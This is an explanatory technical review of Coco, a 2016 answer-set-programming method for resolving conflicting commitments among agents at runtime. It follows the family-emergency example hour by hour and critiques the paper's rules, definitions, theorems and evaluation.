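# Coco, a method for resolving conflicts among agents' commitments at runtime

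## What problem does Coco address, and what does it mean by a commitment?

Coco is a method for deciding what an agent should do when its commitments to different parties conflict. People write the commitments as logical rules and add rules for which commitment takes precedence in which circumstances. A general-purpose solver then computes which commitments stand. Ajmeri, Jiang and colleagues (2016), a team of five then at North Carolina State University, presented *Coco* at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in New York.

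Coco's running example is a family emergency. Alice, a child, falls ill and needs a doctor at once. Society expects her guardian, Bob, to take her to her pediatrician, Carol, but it is a working day and Bob's employer, Steve, expects him at work. Bob cannot be in both places, so he takes Alice to Carol's office and misses work.

Few people would blame him, but that judgment doesn't follow from the two expectations alone. It also requires knowing that getting a sick child to a doctor matters more than turning up for work. Ajmeri and colleagues consider only conflicts of this kind, where someone already knows which commitment takes priority and the remaining task is to apply that knowledge to the case at hand. Coco cannot discover these priorities itself. Someone has to specify them, and if no one has, Coco can at most show that the conflict is unresolved.

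### Rewriting the rules, or deciding the case

One way to prevent such conflicts is to write better rules. *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman, 2008) does something like this for norms, the obligations, permissions and prohibitions that govern a group of software agents. Suppose one norm obliges an agent to deploy a sensor at a grid position with X between 10 and 50 and Y between 5 and 45, and another forbids deploying it where X is between 5 and 60 and Y is between 15 and 40. The procedure removes the overlap by adding constraints that "curtail" the prohibition to two strips, one with X from 5 up to 10 and the other with X above 50 and up to 60. A policy determines which of two conflicting norms to curtail. If there is no policy, the procedure curtails the newly adopted norm.

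Under this approach, Steve's rule would gain an exception for sick children, and another for every other duty that might call Bob away. If a new norm conflicts with all *n* existing norms, and each of those has *c* constraints, the procedure can produce *c*ⁿ curtailed copies of the new norm, although Vasconcelos and colleagues think so many conflicts are unlikely in practice. Ajmeri and colleagues classify this work as design because it shapes the general rules so that conflicts cannot arise. Coco resolves conflicts after they arise, so it has to handle only those that occur, which may be far fewer than those that could.

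The label "design" is a little unfair. Vasconcelos and colleagues run their procedure every time the system adopts a norm, and when it drops one, they roll the rules back to their earlier state and replay the later adoptions. In their survey *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, Santos, Zahn and colleagues, including Vasconcelos, use "design time" only for checks made before the system starts, and they list the curtailment method separately from the tools that work this way. The survey also includes a class of methods from before 2016 that handle conflicts at runtime, so doing this was not new that year.

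The remaining difference is that curtailment changes the general rule, whereas Coco sets aside only one instance of it. When Alice falls ill, the rule that Bob works during work hours stays as written and is overridden only for that day.

Some earlier work came closer. In Ajmeri and colleagues' account, Boella and van der Torre could express which norm supersedes which in what situation, but had no automatic way to find, as events unfold, the instances of norms that nothing supersedes. Oren and colleagues represented norms and their conflicts as a graph and used the agent's preferences to prune it, which removed the losing norms permanently and took no account of time. Criado and colleagues resolved conflicts between instances of norms by optimising over the agent's objectives and preferences, but built the optimisation function into the algorithm. Coco's precedence rules are explicit, separate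 statements, so a person can trace why one commitment took precedence over another.

### Where the commitments come from

Coco takes its idea of a commitment from Singh, one of its authors. In *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* (2013), Singh discusses the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year project in which universities, laboratories and members of the public share underwater vehicles, buoys and data. The initiative would not own most of this equipment, and the collaborators are peers with no authority over one another. They therefore need rules for dealing with each other that still work even though any of them may break one.

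Singh calls such a party a principal. In *Coco* the word covers any autonomous party that can make and receive commitments, whether a person, software agent, organisation or polity. Each of Singh's norms runs from one principal to another, and he distinguishes five types: commitments, authorisations, prohibitions, sanctions and powers. Coco uses only commitments. For example, a researcher who borrows an instrument commits to its owner to return it within an hour of being asked. In a short version of the paper two years later, Singh listed handling conflicts between principals at runtime as an open problem, which is roughly the problem Coco addresses.

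The US Department of Defense funded the work through its Science of Security grant to North Carolina State, under a project led by co-author Jon Doyle. SoS-VO's *Formal Specification and Analysis of Security-Critical Norms and Policies* gives the project's goal as understanding how security properties vary with the norms and policies that govern people and organisations working together. The same five authors also produced a two-page poster on conflicting norms in cybersecurity, which the research portal CPS-VO lists beside the paper. Like the paper, the poster uses a healthcare scenario. Nirav Ajmeri, the first author, is now a senior lecturer in artificial intelligence at the University of Bristol, working on ethics, privacy and cybersecurity in systems of interacting agents.

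### Schemas and instances

Ajmeri and colleagues separate the general commitment, which they call a schema, from the particular cases of it, which they call instances. A schema has five parts:

(dbt, crd, φ, ψ, t_d)

Here dbt is the debtor, who owes the commitment to the creditor, crd. The antecedent φ is the condition that triggers the commitment, and the consequent ψ is what the debtor must then bring about. Once φ begins to hold, ψ must hold at some moment within the next t_d time units.

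One sentence of the paper mistakenly describes the creditor as committed to the debtor. The next sentence has the debtor committed to the creditor, which matches Singh's 2013 definition. The lecture slides *Social Computing and Decentralized AI* (Singh, 2025) still list the debtor as the accountable party.

An instance has four parts: the schema it belongs to, the actual debtor, the actual creditor, and the time at which the antecedent came true for those two. Bob's duty to Alice, if she falls ill at time 10, is

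instance(gCom, bob, alice, 10)

where gCom is the name of the guardian schema. Coco states each part of a schema as an if-then rule, with capitalised words for variables. The rule guardianR(C, G, T) → dbt(gCom, G, T), for example, makes G the debtor of gCom at time T if G is then the guardian of C. Set out part by part, and without the rules' repeated references to debtor and creditor, the schema is:

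```
debtor:      G, where guardianR(C, G, T)
creditor:    C, where guardianR(C, G, T)
antecedent:  sick(C, T)
consequent:  bring(G, C, Ped, T), where pedR(C, Ped, T)
deadline:    3
```

The guardian G is the debtor, and the child C is the creditor. The antecedent holds when C is sick. The consequent holds when G brings C to Ped and Ped is C's pediatrician. The last line sets the deadline at three time units, which represent three hours in the paper, so the story's "immediately" becomes "within three hours".

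The creditor here is Alice, but in the paper's prose, Bob owes this duty to Society. The difference matters because, on Singh's account, a creditor may release a debtor from a commitment, and a sick child should not be able to excuse her guardian from fetching a doctor. Singh's format has a separate place for the organisation within which a norm arises, where Society would fit, but Coco's five-part schema does not. The rules and worked examples all use Alice as the creditor, so this report does too.

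The work schema, wCom, has the same shape. In corrected form it runs:

```
debtor:      Ee, where employer(Ee, Er, T)
creditor:    Er, where employer(Ee, Er, T)
antecedent:  workhour(Ee, Er, T)
consequent:  atWork(Ee, Er, T)
deadline:    0
```

The employee Ee is committed to the employer Er to be at work at every work hour T. The deadline is zero, so being at work an hour later does not count.

The creditor and the antecedent differ from those in the published listing, which has errors in both that appear to be left over from copying the guardian schema. The printed rule for the creditor starts from guardianR(C, G, T), a relation that does not include the employer. Read literally, it makes every principal a creditor of the work commitment as soon as anyone is anyone's guardian. The printed rule for the antecedent requires Ee to be a debtor of gCom instead of wCom, so only guardians would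 have a duty to be at work. The example still comes out right because Bob is a guardian, which may be why the errors remain in both the proceedings and the copy that the authors posted.

### Detached, satisfied, violated

An instance becomes *detached* when its antecedent comes true. The term is standard in this literature but can mislead newcomers, because a detached commitment is one that now binds. If Alice falls ill at 10, Bob's commitment to her detaches at 10 and he has until 13 to fulfill it. If 11 is a work hour, his commitment to Steve both detaches and is due at 11.

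An instance becomes *satisfied* when its consequent first holds, if that happens within the deadline, and it stays satisfied. It becomes *violated* when the deadline arrives, the consequent has not held at any time since detachment, and no other commitment overrides it. Bob violates his commitment to Alice at 13 if he has not taken her to Carol by then. His unmet commitment to Steve is not violated, because another commitment overrides it.

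The formal rule for satisfaction does not quite match this description. It requires the instance to be detached exactly one time unit before the consequent holds, and it does not test the deadline. The rule works for Alice, because Bob's duty to her detaches at 10 and he takes her at 11. It fails for Steve, because Bob's duty to him detaches at 11, so the rule could count it as satisfied only from 12, which is too late for a commitment with no slack. The paper's diagram shows this duty satisfied at 11 if Bob is at work then, so the definition in words is the better one to use.

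### Rules that use "not"

Coco computes with such rules using answer-set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming. The programmer writes rules that describe a problem, and a solver returns sets of facts, called answer sets or stable models, each of which is a possible solution. ASP differs from ordinary logic mainly in how it treats "not". In an ASP rule, "not p" holds when the rules give no way to derive p. Someone reading a timetable reasons the same way when they conclude that there is no 9:15 train because none is listed.

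Dyoub, Costantini and De Gasperis, in *Answer set programming and agents*, give a program of two rules that shows what follows from this. ASP puts the conclusion first, so the arrows point left:

```
q ← not p
p ← not q
```

Under the first rule, q holds if p cannot be derived, and under the second, p holds if q cannot be derived. To find the stable models, one can guess a set of facts and check whether the rules, given that guess, produce exactly that set.

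- Guess that q alone is true. Since p is absent, the first rule yields q. Since q is present, the second rule is blocked. The result is q alone, which matches the guess.
- Guess that p alone is true. By the same reasoning with the letters exchanged, this matches too.
- Guess that both are true. Each rule is now blocked by the other's conclusion, so the rules produce nothing, and the guess fails.
- Guess that neither is true. Both rules fire and produce p and q, and the guess fails again.

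So the program has two stable models. Each supports itself, and the rules give no reason to prefer either. A program may also have no stable model, as with the single rule "p ← not p", which yields p only if p is absent.

If p means "Bob stays at work" and q means "Bob takes Alice to Carol", the two-rule program is a simplified version of Bob's predicament, with two coherent courses of action and no reason to prefer either. Adding q as a fact leaves only one model, in which Bob takes her. Coco's rules are more elaborate, but Ajmeri and colleagues interpret the solver's output in much the same way. They consider a conflict resolved when the stable models agree on which commitments stand, and take disagreement as a sign that the known order of precedence does not settle the matter.

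The rule for violation uses the same "not." An instance counts as not overridden if the solver cannot derive that something overrides it. For example, if nobody has written a precedence rule that a sick child outranks a shift, nothing overrides Bob's commitment to Steve, and he violates it by taking Alice to the doctor.

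## How does Coco find a conflict and decide which commitment prevails?

Coco excuses Bob from work only if the solver can derive that his commitment to Alice overrides his commitment to Steve. The derivation requires a conflict between the two commitment instances and a rule that ranks the guardian's duty higher. Ajmeri and colleagues write the conflict and the ranking as separate rules and use both in the test for violation.

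### The rules

In the rules below, A and B stand for any two instances. The rule for violation is:

```
becomesDetached(A, T1) ∧ dDurationI(A, D) ∧ addition(T1, D, T)
∧ conINotHold(A, T1, T) ∧ ¬dominated(A, T)
    → becomesViolated(A, T)
```

This rule is the earlier definition of violation in symbols. T1 is the time of detachment, D is the time allowed, T is the deadline, and *dominated* is the paper's word for overridden. The rule checks for dominance only at the deadline, which causes problems later.

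The rule for satisfaction is shorter:

```
detached(A, T0) ∧ conI(A, T) ∧ difference(T, T0, 1)
    → becomesSat(A, T)
```

Here conI(A, T) means that A's consequent holds at T. The last condition is the faulty one described earlier, which requires detachment exactly one time unit before.

Two instances conflict under this rule:

```
detached(A, T) ∧ detached(B, T) ∧ ¬(conI(A, T) ↔ conI(B, T))
    → conflicting(A, B, T)
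```

The double arrow is true when its two sides are both true or both false. The rule therefore flags a conflict when exactly one of the two consequents holds at T.

Precedence between instances is called *dominance*. The rule that puts a sick child above a shift is:

```
isInstOf(A, gCom) ∧ isInstOf(B, wCom)
∧ detached(A, T) ∧ detached(B, T) ∧ sameDbtI(A, B)
    → dominates(A, B, T)
```

In the copy that the authors posted, the condition sameDbtI requires both instances to have the same debtor, so Bob's duty to Alice can outrank his own shift but not a colleague's. In the conference proceedings, Ajmeri and colleagues also require the same creditor. Bob owes one duty to Alice and the other to Steve, so that version could not apply here, and he would violate his commitment to Steve by taking Alice to the doctor.

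The last rule combines conflict and dominance:

```
dominates(B, A, T) ∧ conflicting(A, B, T) ∧ ¬dominated(B, T)
∧ detached(A, T) ∧ detached(B, T)
    → dominated(A, T)
```

A higher-ranked commitment overrides a lower-ranked one only while the two conflict and nothing overrides the higher-ranked one. If a third commitment overrides Bob's commitment to Alice, his commitment to Alice no longer excuses him from work.

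This rule defines "dominated" in terms of "not dominated", so it could easily be circular. Ajmeri and colleagues therefore require dominance to be a strict partial order, which is transitive (if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C) and irreflexive (nothing dominates itself). These two properties exclude cycles, because if A and B dominated each other, A would dominate itself. Without cycles, the solver can start from the instances that nothing outranks, mark them as not dominated, and work down. The order is partial because some pairs may have no ranking. Ajmeri and colleagues doubt that anyone could rank every pair in advance when commitments change and unforeseen conflicts arise.

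This requirement appears only in prose. No published rule derives the transitive cases or rejects a cycle, so whoever writes the dominance rules has to check both.

### The family emergency, hour by hour

As before, Alice falls ill at 10, which gives Bob until 13, and his work instance detaches and falls due at 11.

Suppose Bob takes Alice to Carol at 11. The guardian consequent now holds. The solver also needs to know that the work consequent does not, and it gets this from a set of background rules about places:

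1. If the consequent of a guardian instance holds, its debtor is at the hospital, where Carol has her office.
2. Nobody is at two different locations at once, so Bob is not at the company.
3. An employee who is not at the company is not at work, so the work consequent is false.

Exactly one consequent holds, so the two instances conflict. The guardian instance dominates the work instance, and nothing dominates the guardian instance. The work instance is therefore dominated at 11, and the rule for violation does not apply to it. The guardian instance is satisfied at 11.

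If Bob goes to work at 11 instead, he is at the company and not at the hospital, so the guardian consequent is false. The instances conflict again, and the work instance is again dominated. According to the paper, the work instance is also satisfied, because a debtor may still fulfill a dominated commitment, although the rule as printed does not capture this. Bob never takes Alice to the hospital, so at 13 the guardian consequent has not held since 10. Nothing overrides the guardian instance, so it becomes violated.

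One sentence in the paper gives the opposite of this last result, that the guardian instance would not become violated at 13 even if Bob did not take her. The printed rule and the paper's later discussion of the same path both contradict that sentence.

### Two meanings of "conflict"

Ajmeri and colleagues also define conflict in words, saying that instances conflict if their consequents *cannot* hold simultaneously, but under the rule they conflict if one consequent holds and the other does not. The difference does not appear on the paper's two paths, because on each Bob is fulfilling one duty at 11 and so cannot be fulfilling the other.

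Suppose Bob stays at home all day. Neither consequent holds at 11, so there is no conflict under the printed rule. Nothing overrides the work instance, so Bob violates it at 11, and he violates the guardian instance at 13. Under the definition in words, the two duties still conflict at 11 because he could not have been in both places, so the guardian instance overrides the work instance. Bob then has an excuse for missing work, although he did nothing for Alice.

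The printed rule gives the better answer here. In the paper's prose, satisfying the higher duty cancels the violation of the lower one, and Bob satisfies neither duty if he stays at home. But suppose he is driving Alice to the hospital at 11 and arrives at 12. Again neither consequent holds at 11, so under the printed rule he violates his commitment to Steve because he was still on the road, while the definition in words excuses him.

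The table compares the two readings when 11 is the only hour at which Bob has to work.

| What Bob does | Printed rule | Definition in words |
|---|---|---|
| Takes Alice at 11 | Conflict; no violation | Conflict; no violation |
| Works at 11, never takes her | Conflict; violates guardian duty | Conflict; violates guardian duty |
| Stays at home all day | No conflict; violates both duties | Conflict; violates guardian duty |
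| Is on the road at 11, arrives at 12 | No conflict; violates work duty | Conflict; no violation |
| Works at 11, takes her at 12 | Conflict; no violation | Conflict; no violation |

The printed rule can also excuse an agent who could have met both commitments. Suppose Bob also has a commitment to pay for Alice's medicine, ranked above work. He pays online from his sofa at 11 and skips his shift, although he could have paid from his desk. The rule flags a conflict and excuses him because one consequent holds and the other does not. It doesn't check whether fulfilling one commitment prevented him from fulfilling the other.

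It also can't find a conflict without being given what Bob is doing, so it is better suited to judging conduct than to advising on it. If Bob wants advice at 10, someone has to run the solver on each course of action he is considering and compare the results.

### Duties with time to spare

In the last row of the table, Bob works at 11, takes Alice at 12 and meets both deadlines. Under both readings, there is still a conflict at 11, because they compare the consequents at a single moment even though Bob has until 13 to fulfill the guardian duty.

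Günay and Yolum (2011), in *Detecting Conflicts in Commitments*, had already built time into the test. They separate two pieces of information. One is whether two conditions can hold at the same moment, which someone who knows the domain has to supply. The other is whether the commitments' time intervals force them to. A commitment may require its condition at *some* moment in an interval or at *every* moment in it, and this gives three cases for conditions that exclude each other:

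- Two "some moment" commitments conflict only if both intervals are the same single moment.
- A "some moment" commitment conflicts with an "every moment" commitment if the second interval covers the first.
- Two "every moment" commitments conflict if their intervals overlap.

Bob has to take Alice at some moment from 10 to 13 and be at work at 11. Coco correctly finds no conflict, because he can take her at 12. If a single commitment required him to be at work at every moment from 10 to 13, Coco would correctly find a conflict, because that commitment would cover the whole interval for taking Alice.

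Coco can detect a conflict before anyone breaks a commitment. In the Coco paper's example, Charlie has one car to rent out. He promises it to Sally for days 4 to 7 if she pays by day 3, and to Linus for days 6 and 7 if he uses a promotional ticket by day 5. Coco detects a possible conflict on day 1, when Charlie makes the offers. The conflict becomes certain on day 4, when Linus uses his ticket, because Sally has already paid on day 2. Checking each commitment separately would reveal no problem before day 6.

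The test compares commitments two at a time, though, and Coco's work schema creates a separate instance for each work hour. If Bob has to work at 10, 11, 12 and 13, each instance alone leaves him another hour for Alice, so no pair conflicts. Together, the four instances leave him no time for her. Günay and Yolum left conflicts among more than two commitments to future work.

Günay and Yolum's later notion of *feasibility* covers this case. *Engineering Conflict-Free Multiagent Systems* defines a set of commitments as feasible at a given moment if the system can still reach a later state in which all of them are fulfilled. Bob's commitments are feasible at 10 if he has to work only at 11, and infeasible if he has to work every hour through 13. Günay and Yolum give the example of a professor whose lecture falls at the same time as a conference talk. Neither duty is a mistake, and nobody could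 have foreseen the clash when writing the professor's duties.

Feasibility would be a better trigger for Coco's dominance rules than either of Coco's readings of conflict, but it would not replace those rules. Bob would still need them to decide what to drop after learning that he cannot do everything. Günay and Yolum suggest that the professor delegate the lecture to an assistant, make up for it later, or follow an order of preference among the commitments. That order serves the same purpose as dominance, but they put it in the description of the role, and if the description has no such order, they leave the choice to the agent. Coco's dominance rules can depend on the circumstances, as its second example shows.

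### When the other parent is free

In this example Alice falls ill while both parents are at home. Bob is due at work, but his wife, Amy, has the day off. Amy takes Alice to the hospital and Bob goes to work. There are now two guardian instances, one with each parent as debtor, and Ajmeri and colleagues add a rule to rank them:

```
isInstOf(A, gCom) ∧ isInstOf(B, gCom)
∧ detached(A, T) ∧ detached(B, T) ∧ sameCrdI(A, B)
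∧ dbtI(A, G1) ∧ dbtI(B, G2) ∧ (G1 ≠ G2)
∧ available(G1, T) ∧ ¬available(G2, T)
    → dominates(A, B, T)
```

If two guardians owe the same child this duty and only one is available, the available guardian's instance dominates. Someone has to supply the solver with each guardian's availability. Marking Bob unavailable because of a shift gives his job some weight before any rule has compared it with Alice's needs.

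Amy's guardian instance dominates Bob's, which still dominates his work instance. By transitivity, Amy's instance also dominates Bob's work instance. Steve's claim on Bob is now at the bottom of the order, which seems unfavorable to Steve.

The conflicts change the outcome. Suppose Amy takes Alice at 11 while Bob is at work. Amy's guardian consequent holds, Bob's guardian consequent does not, and Bob's work consequent does. The printed rule then gives:

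- Amy's guardian instance conflicts with Bob's and overrides it.
- Bob's guardian instance conflicts with his work instance but cannot override it, because it is itself overridden.
- Amy's guardian instance does not conflict with Bob's work instance, because both consequents hold.

Bob's commitment to Steve therefore stands, as the authors intend. This follows from one extra ranking and the condition that an overridden instance cannot override anything, so nobody had to write an exception for days when the other parent is free.

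This result, however, depends on reading the printed conflict rule literally. Under the definition in words, the parents' guardian instances do not conflict, because both parents could take Alice to the hospital. Amy's instance then cannot override Bob's, which stands and overrides his work instance. If Bob goes to work and leaves the trip to Amy, he violates his commitment to Alice at 13. The definition in words handles the drive to the hospital but fails on this example, and the printed rule does the reverse.

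Even the printed rule can give the wrong result at Bob's deadline. His guardian instance is overridden at 11, but the violation rule tests for dominance at the deadline, which is 13. If Amy's visit counts as a fact only at 11, then at 13 neither parent's guardian consequent holds, so there is no longer a conflict and Bob violates his commitment two hours after Alice saw the doctor. The result is correct if the visit remains true once it has happened and Bob is still unavailable at 13, but the paper includes no rule that keeps the visit true. The background rules would also have to change, since they place a guardian at the hospital for as long as the consequent holds. It would be simpler to rewrite the duty so that each guardian has to see that *someone* takes Alice, which Amy's visit would fulfill for both parents.

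### When both parents are equally far away

If neither parent is available, Ajmeri and colleagues propose that whoever is closer to Alice should take her. The distance rule replaces the last two conditions of the availability rule with the conditions that neither guardian is available and that D1 ≤ D2, where D1 and D2 are the distances of G1 and G2 from the child. If Amy is 3 km away and Bob is 8 km away, Amy's instance dominates Bob's. If both are 5 km away, D1 ≤ D2 is true whichever parent is G1, so each parent's instance dominates the other's, which breaks the strict order that Ajmeri and colleagues require.

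What happens next depends on whether the two instances conflict. If neither parent goes, or both do, the printed rule finds no conflict, so neither instance overrides the other. If Amy alone goes, the instances conflict, and the solver has to work with two statements:

- Bob's instance is dominated if Amy's is not.
- Amy's instance is dominated if Bob's is not.

These have the same form as the two-rule program for p and q in the previous section, so they also have two stable models. In one, Amy's guardian instance stands and Bob's is overridden. In the other, Bob's stands and Amy's is overridden, although Amy is the parent who took Alice to the doctor. If Amy was also due at work, she has an excuse only in the first model, where her guardian duty overrides her work duty.

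Replacing ≤ with < would restore the strict order but leave equally distant parents unranked, so someone would have to add a tie-breaking rule.

Longer cycles can be worse, leaving no stable model at all. Under the definition of conflict in words, and with no rule for transitivity, this happens when three duties exclude one another and the first dominates the second, the second dominates the third, and the third dominates the first. If the first duty stands, the second is overridden, so the third stands and overrides the first. If the first is overridden, the second stands and overrides the third, which leaves nothing to override the first. The printed conflict rule happens to avoid this problem, because three consequents that are each either true or false cannot all differ from one another. Ajmeri and colleagues list handling dominance cycles among their directions for future work.

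## What did the authors prove, and what did they test?

Ajmeri and colleagues prove three theorems and demonstrate Coco on one scenario. The theorems start from a *snapshot*, which is the solver's input at a given moment. It contains the facts about the detached instances and their circumstances, plus the rules for reasoning about them.

### Which commitments survive

Definition 1 in the paper calls a set of detached instances *nondominated* if every member meets two conditions:

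- (a) No detached instance that conflicts with it, inside or outside the set, dominates it.
- (b) It does not conflict with any other member of the set.

A nondominated set is *saturated* if it includes every detached instance that meets condition (a). One can therefore look for a saturated set by collecting all these instances and checking whether any two conflict. If none do, the collection is the saturated set. Otherwise, no saturated set exists, because it would have to include two conflicting instances.

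Suppose Bob takes Alice to Carol at 11. His guardian instance meets (a) and his work instance does not, so the saturated set contains only the guardian instance. (One sentence in the paper also includes the overridden work instance in this set, which contradicts the definition.) Without the rule that ranks a sick child above a shift, both instances meet (a) but conflict with each other. Each forms a nondominated set on its own, and neither set is saturated.

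A saturated set can exist even when the snapshot leaves a conflicting pair unranked, although Ajmeri and colleagues describe such a set as a sign that every conflicting pair is ranked. Suppose Bob has also promised to meet a friend at the hospital at 11, which conflicts with his shift, and nobody has ranked the two. He can keep the promise while he is there with Alice. His guardian duty already overrides the shift, so the guardian duty and the promise form a saturated set. This seems right, since the promise doesn't need to be ranked against a commitment that is already overridden.

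### Do the stable models reveal a missing priority?

Theorem 1 links this definition to the solver's output. For each stable model, Ajmeri and colleagues take a largest possible set of detached instances that do not conflict with one another and that nothing dominates in that model. The theorem states that a saturated set exists exactly when the snapshot has at least one stable model and all its stable models give the same set. If the theorem holds, stable models that give different sets would reveal a missing priority. For example, Ajmeri and colleagues expect "two or more stable models" without the rule ranking Alice above work.

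The printed rules would not produce them. The rules mark an instance as dominated only if another instance dominates it, and without the ranking rule, no instance dominates another. If the snapshot includes what Bob does, the solver returns a single stable model, in which the two instances conflict and neither overrides the other. No saturated set exists, even though there is only one model and therefore no disagreement between models.

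Read literally, this is a counterexample to Theorem 1. The theorem assumes that each model has one set, but the single model here has two largest sets, the guardian instance alone and the work instance alone. One could reply that the model therefore does not "give the same set", but that reply conflicts with the theorem's assumption. The proof omits this direction as immediate from the definitions.

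Getting two models would take an extra rule, such as one that keeps either of two unranked, conflicting instances if it does not keep the other. The authors' tool may have had one, but the paper does not print it. It would be simpler to have the solver report the problem directly:

```
conflicting(A, B, T) ∧ ¬dominated(A, T) ∧ ¬dominated(B, T)
    → unresolved(A, B, T)
```

### The definition and the second example

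A larger problem arises on the day when Amy takes Alice to the doctor and Bob goes to work. Coco's rules keep Bob's work instance because his guardian instance is overridden, and an overridden instance cannot override another. Definition 1 has no such exception, so condition (a) excludes the work instance because Bob's guardian instance still dominates it and conflicts with it.

| Instance | Coco's rules | Definition 1 |
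|---|---|---|
| Amy's guardian duty | Stands | Included |
| Bob's guardian duty | Overridden | Excluded |
| Bob's work duty | Stands | Excluded |

By the definition, then, Bob has no surviving duty to go to work, although Amy is looking after Alice.

An earlier version of the method may explain the mismatch. In *Expressing and Reasoning about Conflicting Norms in Cybersecurity* (Jiang, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2016), a poster the same team presented that April, one instance suppresses another whenever the two conflict and the first dominates the second, even if a third instance suppresses the first. Definition 1 fits that simpler rule. The poster also leaves examples with several levels of norms to future work, and the day with both parents is such an example. This is speculation, but the authors may have added the exception to the rule for this example without updating the definition.

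Theorem 1 holds here, with one stable model and one saturated set, which contains only Amy's guardian instance. But Coco's rules leave a different set of commitments in force, so the theorem does not show that Coco's verdict is correct. The two sets are guaranteed to match only when no overridden instance outranks another instance that it conflicts with. This is true of Bob's original dilemma but not of the example that best shows why Coco's extra condition is useful.

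The repair is to change condition (a) so that only an instance that itself stands can exclude another. Dominance has no cycles, so one can start with the highest-ranked instances and work down, as the rules already do. The sets used in Theorem 1 also need correcting, because their definition excludes any instance that another dominates, even if the two do not conflict.

### Is the computation tractable?

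According to Theorem 2, finding a saturated set, or establishing that none exists, takes as much computation as finding the snapshot's stable models. Ajmeri and colleagues call this tractable, which in complexity theory normally means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. Theorem 2 does not establish a polynomial bound, because finding stable models can be much harder.

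How hard it is to decide whether a program has a stable model depends largely on two of its features. The first is whether the program is *stratified*, meaning that its uses of "not" form layers, so the solver can finish each layer before another rule negates its results. The second is whether its rules contain variables. Most solvers eliminate variables by *grounding*, which means writing out a copy of each rule for the possible values of its variables. Eiter, Faber and colleagues (2008) give the complexity of this decision problem in *Complexity results for answer set programming with bounded predicate arities and implications*. The table shows their results for programs whose rules each have at most one conclusion.

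| Program | Stratified | Any use of "not" |
|---|---|---|
| No variables | P | NP-complete |
| Variables, with a fixed limit on arguments per predicate | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Variables, no limit | EXP | NEXP |

Problems in P can be solved in polynomial time, while NP-complete problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm. The two classes in the middle row allow a polynomial-time procedure to call a solver for NP problems, and Σ₂ᵖ also allows the procedure to guess. The bottom row allows exponential time.

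Coco's rules have variables, but a fixed set of rules has a fixed number of variables, so grounding the rules increases their size only polynomially. If dominance has no cycles, the grounded rules for dominance are stratified once the solver discards the copies whose dominance condition is false. If the background rules are stratified too, Coco belongs in the top left cell, and the word "tractable" is justified. The paper requires dominance to have no cycles, but it does not make this argument.

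The same condition explains why counting stable models cannot reveal a missing priority. Eiter and colleagues note that a stratified program of this kind has at most one stable model, however many pairs of commitments are unranked.

The guarantee doesn't hold when there are cycles. Suppose that in each of twenty families, the parents are equally far from a sick child and one of them goes. The solver can decide whose duty stands in two ways for each family, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, stable models. It can check whether a particular commitment stands in every model without listing them all, but the check is still hard in the worst case.

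Polynomial growth can also require a lot of computation. The rule about which parent is available has five variables and the rule about distance has eight, so substituting 100 constants in every possible combination would produce 10¹⁰ copies of the first rule and 10¹⁶ of the second. Grounding programs avoid most of this by skipping combinations that the facts rule out, but Eiter and colleagues still describe grounding as a bottleneck. The paper has no timings to show how much it would slow Coco.

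### Reaching good outcomes without sanctions

Theorem 3 concerns what can happen next. It relies on Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, a 2013 paper on how adding norms to a system changes what its agents can do without penalty. Each of their norms has a triggering condition, something to achieve or avoid, a deadline and a sanction for violation. They define two properties:

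- **Liveness:** agents can reach a desirable state without incurring sanctions, or with no more than an acceptable number.
- **Safety:** agents cannot reach an undesirable state without incurring at least some minimum of sanctions.

Safety in this sense does not make a bad outcome impossible. It only puts a price on it.

To check these properties, Alechina and colleagues start with a transition system, a map of the states the world can be in and the moves between them. They follow the possible paths, attach a sanction wherever a path violates a norm, and test whether any path has the required outcome and few enough sanctions.

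Suppose Carol's only free appointment is at 11, when Bob is due at work. If both of his commitments carry sanctions, he incurs a sanction for missing work on every path where he takes Alice to Carol, so the liveness property "Alice sees Carol and Bob incurs no sanction" fails. If only the surviving guardian commitment carries a sanction, the property holds.

Ajmeri and colleagues translate the snapshot, its saturated set and the property into statements without variables and pass them to this checker. Theorem 3 states that the checker returns "yes" exactly when the property holds. In the proof, they mostly assert that the translation is correct. They don't explain how a snapshot, which describes one moment, provides the map of possible moves that the checker needs, or where the sanctions come from, since Coco's commitments have none. They also don't explain why the saturated set stays fixed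 while the checker explores different futures, even though which commitments conflict depends on what Bob does under the printed conflict rule.

The mismatch in Definition 1 also affects the checker. On the day when Amy takes Alice, the saturated set omits Bob's work duty, so the checker would report that he can skip work without penalty, even though that would be a violation under Coco's rules.

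Checking these properties is PSPACE-complete. The memory required grows only polynomially, but the known algorithms can take exponential time. The introduction to the Coco paper lists tractable liveness and safety checking among its results, which is hard to reconcile with this complexity. Theorem 3 also uses an algorithm that guesses a suitable path, a kind that Alechina and colleagues call "primarily of theoretical interest". They provide a more concrete method that takes time exponential in the size of the property being checked.

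### The evidence

The Coco paper's evidence is the family emergency, followed hour by hour, and the variant with Amy. Ajmeri and colleagues report which commitments Coco found satisfied, violated or overridden in the original scenario, and explain how the added rules settle the variant. This shows that people can write such a case in Coco's language and get the intended answer. The team didn't report running times, compare Coco with another method, test it with users or use data from a working system. They also wrote all the rules themselves. Having outsiders write them would be a harder test, since the team's own listings contain errors.

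In their April 2016 poster, Jiang and colleagues said they would next run a study with human subjects to compare their ASP tool with existing alternatives on how much people can express and how easily they learn to use each one. The team does not seem to have published results from that study or released the tool's code.

Two of the project's other reports on SoS-VO mention evaluations, but neither is clearly a test of Coco. The April 2016 report mentions a user study, but lists it with NoReST, a separate method for formalising requirements. The July 2016 report describes an evaluation against a method based on legal concepts and a method without formal modelling, with "preliminary results" showing more correct and more complete requirements. It lists the Coco paper among the project's publications, but calls the evaluated method only "our approach", which by then also covered authorisations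 and prohibitions. Those measures also suggest that the evaluation tested how well people write requirements rather than how well a solver settles conflicts between them.

The project's reports from January and April 2017 describe further work on conflicting norms, again without a user study of the tool. *Desen* (2019), a paper whose authors include Ajmeri and Singh, reports a study with human subjects, but the study did not test Coco. It found that a design process based on reusable patterns helped people with little experience of norms or conceptual modelling.

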